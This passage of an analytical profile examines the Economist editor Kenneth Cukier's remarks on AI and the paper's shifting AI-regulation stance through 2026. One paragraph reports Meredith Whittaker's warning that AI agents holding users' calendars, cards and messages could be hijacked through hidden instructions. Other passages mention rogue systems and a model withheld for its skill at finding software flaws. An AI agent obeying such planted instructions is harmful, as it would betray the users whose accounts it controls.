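Cukier is a Quaker, and since 2024 he has often talked about AI and religion. DLD's *Kenneth Cukier* lists a 2024 talk on AI, spirituality and "a new humanism". In November 2025 he taught a four-week online course, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), for Woodbrooke, a Quaker learning centre. One session covered the alignment problem (how to make AI follow human values) and "defence tech", or how to make sure that AI weapons "don't wipe us out". The course description includes the question of how faith groups could help shape the technology, but no answer. He had told Brenner that faith groups had a major role to play, but did not say whether this meant lobbying for laws, advising companies or something else.

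The description also calls AI creative and able to generate new knowledge. If those are Cukier's words, he had changed his mind since 2023, at least about how much machines can create.

He told Brenner that people are too quick to be for or against technology in general, when they should ask which technology is being used, by whom, and for what. At DLD in January 2026 he applied this to weapons, arguing that AI could help minimise casualties. More accurate targeting might well spare civilians in any one strike, but it could also make strikes cheaper and more frequent, so total casualties might still rise, and much would depend on who had the weapons.

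### Results nobody can explain

His longest recent interview is *Go All In on AI*, a Digital Disruption podcast from about the end of 2025. In it, Cukier said the real value of AI is that it can learn things people do not know, and gave the example of a Google study of retina scans. He said the algorithm could tell from the scan alone whether a person smoked (about 85% of the time), their age to within five years (about 75%) and their sex (about 97%). Eye doctors had not known that a scan could show a person's sex.

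Two of these figures are wrong. In the 2018 study, Ryan Poplin and colleagues reported 0.97 for sex, but as an "area under the curve", not as accuracy. It means that if the model is shown one man and one woman, there is a 97% chance that it gives the man the higher score for being male. Labelling people one at a time is harder. If the scores for each sex follow bell curves of equal width, 0.97 corresponds to an accuracy of about 91%, so the model would mislabel about nine people in 100, where Cukier said three. For smoking, the area under the curve was only 0.71. Roughly nine in ten people in the main test group did not smoke, so a program that called everybody a non-smoker would beat Cukier's 85%. His figure for age is about right, since the average error was 3.3 years. The model predicted heart attacks and similar events, the study's medical purpose, about as well as a standard risk calculator.

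Cukier expected AI would soon reach conclusions that people cannot follow at all, "but we will know that it's going to be valid". In 2013 he and Mayer-Schönberger had feared that such systems would leave nobody accountable; by 2025 he sounded much more relaxed. Whether we can know a result is valid depends on the case. Researchers could check the retina model because each patient's sex was already on file. They might have to wait years to check a cancer forecast, and a new rocket may have no launch records to check against.

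He did see that errors would matter more in such cases. He asked what society will do when the 3% is a missed cancer or a rocket that explodes on launch, but did not answer. His 2013 book with Mayer-Schönberger had relied on liability, and the EU has gone some way in that direction. Under a directive covering products sold after 9 December 2026, patients can claim compensation from the maker of defective diagnostic software without proving negligence. They must still show that the software was defective, though courts can presume a defect when the technology makes proof too difficult. A test that misses 3% of cancers, as its maker said it would, may not be defective, in which case the patients whose cancers it misses could not claim compensation under the directive.

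Cukier was firmer about misuse. He called the retina study low-stakes because the scans already existed and the new purpose was beneficial. But if somebody used scans to identify a person's race, or another trait that could expose them to harm, he said, "then we should say, hey, you shouldn't use this", and ask how to build safeguards. This is again accountability for use, though he was describing the job of good journalism and did not say who should enforce the safeguards. Since February 2025 the EU's AI Act has banned a practice close to his example, sorting individuals by biometric data to infer their race, with some exceptions.

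A ban on using AI for a particular purpose does not cover unintended effects. In 2022 Judy Gichoya and colleagues showed that models could identify patients' self-reported race from chest X-rays, but the researchers could not establish how. A model built to find pneumonia might therefore treat patients of different races differently without being designed to. An auditor would have to compare the model's error rates across groups to detect this.

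In the same interview, Cukier imagined a world where a cancer scan costs a penny and toilets collect the data at every flush. He described the benefits at length, including earlier diagnosis and new knowledge about how cancers develop. He did not say who would hold the data or whether anyone could opt out.

### "Do all 15"

Cukier advised companies to try everything. If a firm has 15 ideas for using language models, and five are good, five middling and five laughable, he said it should do all 15, even if that costs too much. He was not troubled by a well-known study that found 95% of corporate AI projects were failing, and was surprised that as many as 5% worked. He said that by the time a project has a budget and the general counsel's approval, it is too late to look for the real value. He would look instead at what an executive does with AI at home in the evening, with work due the next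 day.

This is hard to reconcile with accountability for use. An executive who pastes customer records into a chatbot at 9pm has not assessed the risks, and the company's lawyers will not know about it. Cukier may have been thinking only of harmless experiments. *The Economist*'s own experiments, as he described them, were fairly cautious. Human editors check the article summaries that AI produces, and the paper dropped its AI translations of news briefs because they were not quite good enough to justify the effort. When discussing data rather than language models, he advised firms to be "very careful" and cited Edmund Burke.

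He also said that "really idiotic companies" hand work over to the machine and let it run amok, while smart ones keep people in charge. On this point he praised a "great paper", *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), by the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They expect AI to change the economy over decades, as electricity did, and people to spend more and more of their work controlling AI systems. Cukier used their comparison with machinery, where people set the limits, supervise and handle unusual cases.

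The paper's policy advice goes well beyond supervision. Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to make society resilient to many kinds of failure, and to gather better evidence by funding research on risks, requiring companies to report incidents and protecting whistleblowers. They oppose attempts to keep powerful models in a few hands, which they think would be hard to enforce and would create single points of failure. They would put most defences against misuse downstream of the model. For example, a chatbot asked for a persuasive email cannot distinguish marketing from phishing, but an email filter can often catch the phishing. Cukier endorsed the point about human supervision but did not mention the other proposals, so his remarks don't show whether he supports them.

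Supervision is also harder for the systems he had described earlier in the interview, whose reasoning nobody can follow. A carpenter can see when a power saw leaves the line, but a doctor supervising one of these models cannot judge whether its reasoning is sound for a particular patient. The doctor can still check the scan, look up the model's record and order a second test.

### No stated position on generative AI rules

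Cukier appears to have said nothing under his own name about the EU's AI Act, a pause in AI development, or whether AI companies should regulate themselves. Chace's write-up begins with the March 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, but he and Cukier recorded the podcast before the letter came out. The automatic transcript of Digital Disruption wrongly has Cukier saying that he is "not totally anti GDPR"; he and the host were discussing GDP, not European data protection.

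At a UN conference in July 2025, Cukier interviewed Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging service Signal, about AI agents that book restaurants or answer messages for their users. The interview is recorded in Digital Watch's *Delegated decisions, amplified risks* (2025). Such an agent needs access to the user's calendar, credit card and messages, and Whittaker warned that an attacker could hijack it with hidden instructions. She wanted developers to be able to shut agents out of their apps, and governments to set security standards when they buy AI. Cukier suggested that Signal might simply stay away from agents, and asked whether she objected to agents as such or to the way companies were building them. He also quoted the philosopher Alfred North Whitehead's idea that civilisation advances as people do more things without thinking. He did not say whether he agreed with her proposals.

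## The Economist's line on AI policy and Cukier's part in it

Cukier has said little under his own name about rules for generative AI (models that produce text, images, sound or code). *The Economist* has published a good deal on the subject while he has been one of its senior editors, but most of it is unsigned, because the paper holds that what is written matters more than who wrote it. Journalists debate its "leaders", the editorials that state the paper's opinion, at weekly meetings open to all editorial staff. One or more journalists write each leader, others edit it, and the editor-in-chief makes the final decision.

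News reports and explainers are unsigned too. They often contain opinions, but they don't commit the paper to a position as a leader does. The paper names the correspondent who writes a special report and the outsider who writes a guest essay. The political scientist Henry Farrell, for example, published a guest essay in December 2023 that likened AI's "big rift" to a religious schism.

Readers can therefore attribute to Cukier his 2010 special report, his books and essays, and what he says in interviews, but they cannot tell whether he drafted a particular leader, argued against it or had no part in it.

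### "The data deluge"

Only one leader, *The data deluge*, allows a close comparison with Cukier's signed work. The paper printed it with his special report in February 2010. The leader is unsigned. Cukier is the obvious candidate because he had just written the report, but a colleague could have drafted the leader from his text.

The paper adopted three of his proposals. The first was user control, although the leader left out the right to correct mistakes. Cukier had complained about the industry's excuses, whereas the leader held up Google as an example for letting users delete their search histories and adjust the advertising aimed at them. The two texts agree on the second proposal, disclosing security breaches. The leader's reason was that disclosure would make bosses take security more seriously.

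They differ most on the third, the yearly security audit. Cukier would have kept the findings on large companies confidential, whereas the leader called for audits of organisations in general, with a published grade but the details of any faults kept secret. A public grade suits the argument better, because the paper predicted that customers would favour firms that manage data well, and they can do that only if they see the results. Restaurants in Los Angeles have displayed hygiene grades on this principle since 1998. But thieves could also use bad grades to choose which companies to attack, a drawback the leader did not mention.

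In this leader, The Economist did not take up Cukier's idea that people own the data trail they leave online, his suggestion of a role for the World Trade Organisation, or his principle that nobody should suffer for something a computer predicts they might do. It hoped that transparency would make "intricate regulation that could stifle innovation" unnecessary. The leader is an incomplete guide to Cukier's opinions because it omits the free-will argument, which he went on making for years.

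### Podcast host and editor

Cukier was also the paper's commentary editor before taking his current post as deputy executive editor, according to IE University's *Chairs & Speakers*. For years he hosted *Babbage*, the paper's weekly podcast on science and technology. A biography from the Institute of Art and Ideas still calls him a co-host, but he seems to have stopped by 2023, and he spoke of the podcast in the past tense to Digital Disruption in about late 2025.

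The episode he recalled there was the paper's coverage of the Great Barrington Declaration, a 2020 proposal by scientists to shield people vulnerable to covid-19 and let everybody else live normally. The paper's science team examined the plan over three pages and concluded that it would not work. Cukier interviewed people on all sides, and said that the plan's supporters thanked him for taking it seriously even though the paper had called it "bonkers". He hoped the paper treated AI the same way. He also said it had always warned readers about boosterism.

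Chace, in *Most media coverage of AI is weak*, viewed those warnings less favourably. For the first few years after the field's breakthrough in 2012, he wrote, *The Economist* "used to delight in sneering about AI hype". By 2023 he found it hard to think of an outlet that explained AI better, and he believed that Cukier "played a significant role in that change". Chace published this opinion after having Cukier as a guest on his podcast, and he did not name any article or decision that Cukier had influenced. He was also judging how well the paper explained AI, not the laws it favoured.

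Cukier's part in the paper's own use of AI is better documented, because he has described it himself. Staff at first had many ideas for generating more material, but decided that readers valued the paper for publishing less than its rivals. They instead used language models to produce the summaries that human editors check. They also built a chatbot called Ask Ann, named after the colleague who used to answer journalists' practical questions. It answers questions on anything from a missed housing allowance to how to avoid being kidnapped on assignment, and journalists it can't help can still ask Ann herself. Cukier did not say whether anybody checks the chatbot's advice, though a wrong answer about kidnapping could be far more serious than a clumsy summary. By July 2026 the paper was also offering AI narration of its leaders.

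### From inspections to control over releases

The paper set out its position on generative AI in The Economist's *How to worry wisely about artificial intelligence* (2023), a leader of April that year. It appeared a month after the open letter calling for a six-month pause. The paper compared three approaches to regulation:

- Britain planned to apply existing laws to AI, with no new rules or regulator. America was doing much the same.
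- The European Union's draft law sorted uses of AI by risk, from music recommendations to self-driving cars. Monitoring and disclosure became stricter as the risk rose, and a few uses were banned.
- Some critics wanted governments to treat AI like medicines, with a dedicated regulator, strict tests and approval before release. China already required registration and a security review, though the paper suspected that its motives were mainly political.

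The Economist judged the EU's model "closest to the mark", though it found the classification "overwrought" and would have preferred broad principles. It argued that companies should have to disclose how they train, run and monitor their systems, and accept inspections. It thought a pause would be an over-reaction and could not be enforced.

This preference for moderate rules depended on the worst risks being remote. The paper argued that disaster scenarios involved guesswork and a leap from existing technology, that people could deny a rogue system the energy, money and computing power it would need, and that experts tend to overstate the dangers in their own field. According to a news report in the same issue, the median AI expert saw a 3.9% chance that AI would kill all but a few thousand people by 2100, while the median "superforecaster", someone with a strong record in prediction, put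 it at 0.38%. The report suggested that people who think AI is important are more likely to study it, which would bias the experts' answers. But the experts may also know more about AI, so the gap alone is not evidence of which group is right.

The Economist acknowledged in the leader that governments might need treaties like those on nuclear weapons if evidence of existential risk emerged. In the meantime, it suggested, they could set up a research body modelled on CERN, the European physics laboratory, to watch for such evidence.

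The Economist's *The world wants to regulate AI, but does not quite know how* (2023), a report in the Business section, previewed the British government's AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park that November. About 100 politicians and executives were due to attend, but there was no agreement on what to police, how to do it, or who should do it. Neither this report nor the paper's next survey of the subject was a leader.

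*The Economist* gave more of its own opinion in *Risks and rules*, an explainer from about August 2024. It agreed with policymakers' shift in focus from human extinction to harms such as biased lending and deepfakes (faked videos of real people). Its examples of suitable laws were making deepfakes a crime and requiring audits of the AI systems that government agencies use. It also asked whether the technology itself needs rules or only its applications. The EU had chosen mostly to regulate applications, with extra duties for the makers of the most powerful models. In America, President Joe Biden had ordered companies to notify the government and share safety-test results if they used more than 10^26 computing operations to train a model. Donald Trump revoked that order in January 2025.

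In April 2026 the paper's line changed. Anthropic announced on 7 April that its new model, Claude Mythos, was too good at finding software flaws for general release. It gave about 50 big firms access so they could strengthen their defences. The Economist's *America wakes up to AI's dangerous power* (2026), a leader published nine days after the announcement, concluded that a laissez-faire approach was "no longer politically tenable or strategically wise". It sketched a scheme in which vetted users would get powerful models first. Before a company could sell a model widely, the government could demand certificates from industry-led bodies that had tested it for different uses. This is close to the medicine-style approval that the paper had passed over in 2023, except that industry would do the testing.

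The Economist listed serious objections to this scheme. The scheme would strengthen the established AI companies and put firms without early access at a disadvantage. Open-source developers might ignore it. Companies would have huge incentives to lobby, under what The Economist called "the most openly corrupt administration of America's modern political era". But The Economist thought nationalisation would be no better, because engineers can move to another company. It said that safety would eventually require co-operation with China.

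Anthropic sponsors The Economist's "Insider" shows, as the paper disclosed in *The squabble between America's government and Anthropic*, a 2026 news report on the company's row with the Pentagon. The paper did not mention the sponsorship in its April leader, which called the decision to hold Mythos back wise. But the leader also warned that limited releases would let model-makers charge higher prices and entrench their position, a criticism that a sponsor would be unlikely to welcome.

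On 12 June the Trump administration told Anthropic to block foreigners from Mythos and from Fable, a version with more safeguards. Anthropic decided it could comply only by withdrawing the models from everyone. The Economist wrote in that week's cover leader, *AI has granted America vast new power* (2026), that everyone now knew the American government could decide who may use "the world's most important technology". Two weeks later OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 Sol to a handful of partners. The Economist's news report *Donald Trump's AI regime is opaque, unpredictable — and unsustainable* described the result as a licensing system in practice, although an executive order of 2 June had expressly disclaimed one.

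The Economist made its fullest proposal in *America should not imprison frontier AI*, an unsigned opinion piece from about the beginning of July. The paper argued that long restrictions would not work, because Chinese models that anyone can download were only months behind. It also argued that the restrictions would be dangerous. If regulators held back several generations of models, the few people with access would gain great power, and everyone else would face a sudden jump in capability when the models were released. The paper instead wanted a formal evaluation period, followed by release in stages to trusted institutions. Elected politicians would decide how much risk to accept, then leave the technical work to industry bodies under government supervision, as in American finance and electric power.

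The paper's position was therefore closest to Google's. According to the June news report, Google favoured an industry-funded body, whereas Anthropic and OpenAI wanted a government agency, and only Anthropic wanted the government to be able to veto releases. Later in July Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, suggested a public-private regulator in an interview with *The Economist*, which called his idea "similar to our own thoughts".

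The electricity precedent is less encouraging than it sounds, because for decades American power companies followed reliability standards that their own industry council wrote but could not enforce. Congress made such standards compulsory in 2005, two years after a blackout that affected about 50m people. An industry body for AI would need legal powers to enforce its standards from the start. The July piece proposed government supervision, but did not explain how this would stop the lobbying that The Economist had warned of in April. The piece's timetable is easier to defend, because even if Chinese developers catch up within a year, a few months' delay gives banks and hospitals time to repair their software.

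*Artificially incautious*, a briefing of July 2025, explained that AI companies would not slow development alone because each assumes that its rivals would press ahead and that whoever gets there first will take most of the gains. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless called for a slowdown, according to CBS News' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says "exponential" growth of AI* (2026).

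The Economist's 2023 case against a pause is somewhat weaker now. It can no longer rely on existing models being far from dangerous, because by April 2026 the paper itself was calling AI's capabilities "alarmingly powerful". The objection that a pause would be hard to enforce has held up better. The American government showed in June that it could take a finished model off the market, but stopping companies from training new ones would require inspectors in data centres, and only a treaty would bind Chinese laboratories.

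### Where the paper and Cukier agree

Like Cukier in 2019, The Economist argued in its 2023 leader that outsiders should inspect algorithms and that the rules should depend on what a system is for. It also used similar examples. Cukier had contrasted self-driving cars with YouTube recommendations, and The Economist used cars and music recommendations to describe the EU's scale of risk. The similar examples don't show that Cukier was involved in the leader, because any writer on the subject might choose them to contrast a system that can kill with one that can't.

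The industry bodies of 2026 also resemble the algorithmists of 2013, whose profession was to set its own rules. *The Economist* would give the government a larger role, with public officials permanently supervising the testers. Hassabis arrived at much the same design, so the resemblance doesn't show that Cukier wrote the paper's leaders. *The Economist* has argued for free markets since 1843, and Cukier has worked there for more than two decades. He may have brought these ideas to the paper, picked them up from it, or joined a paper he already agreed with.

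In 2013 and 2019 Cukier was mainly concerned with decisions about particular people and with particular uses, such as loans, prison sentences and cars. But The Economist now calls for testing the most capable models before anyone has settled on a use for them. Accountability for use requires a company to assess the risk of each use, which it can't do when the same model can draft an email or attack a hospital's network.

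Cukier's reported views differ most from The Economist's on what machines will be able to do. Chace reported in 2023 that Cukier thought human-level AI unattainable. In July 2026 The Economist began a cover leader, *Should you be afraid of Elon Musk?*, by predicting that the most advanced models will "soon be able to think better than people". Cukier may have changed his mind, or his colleagues may have overruled him.
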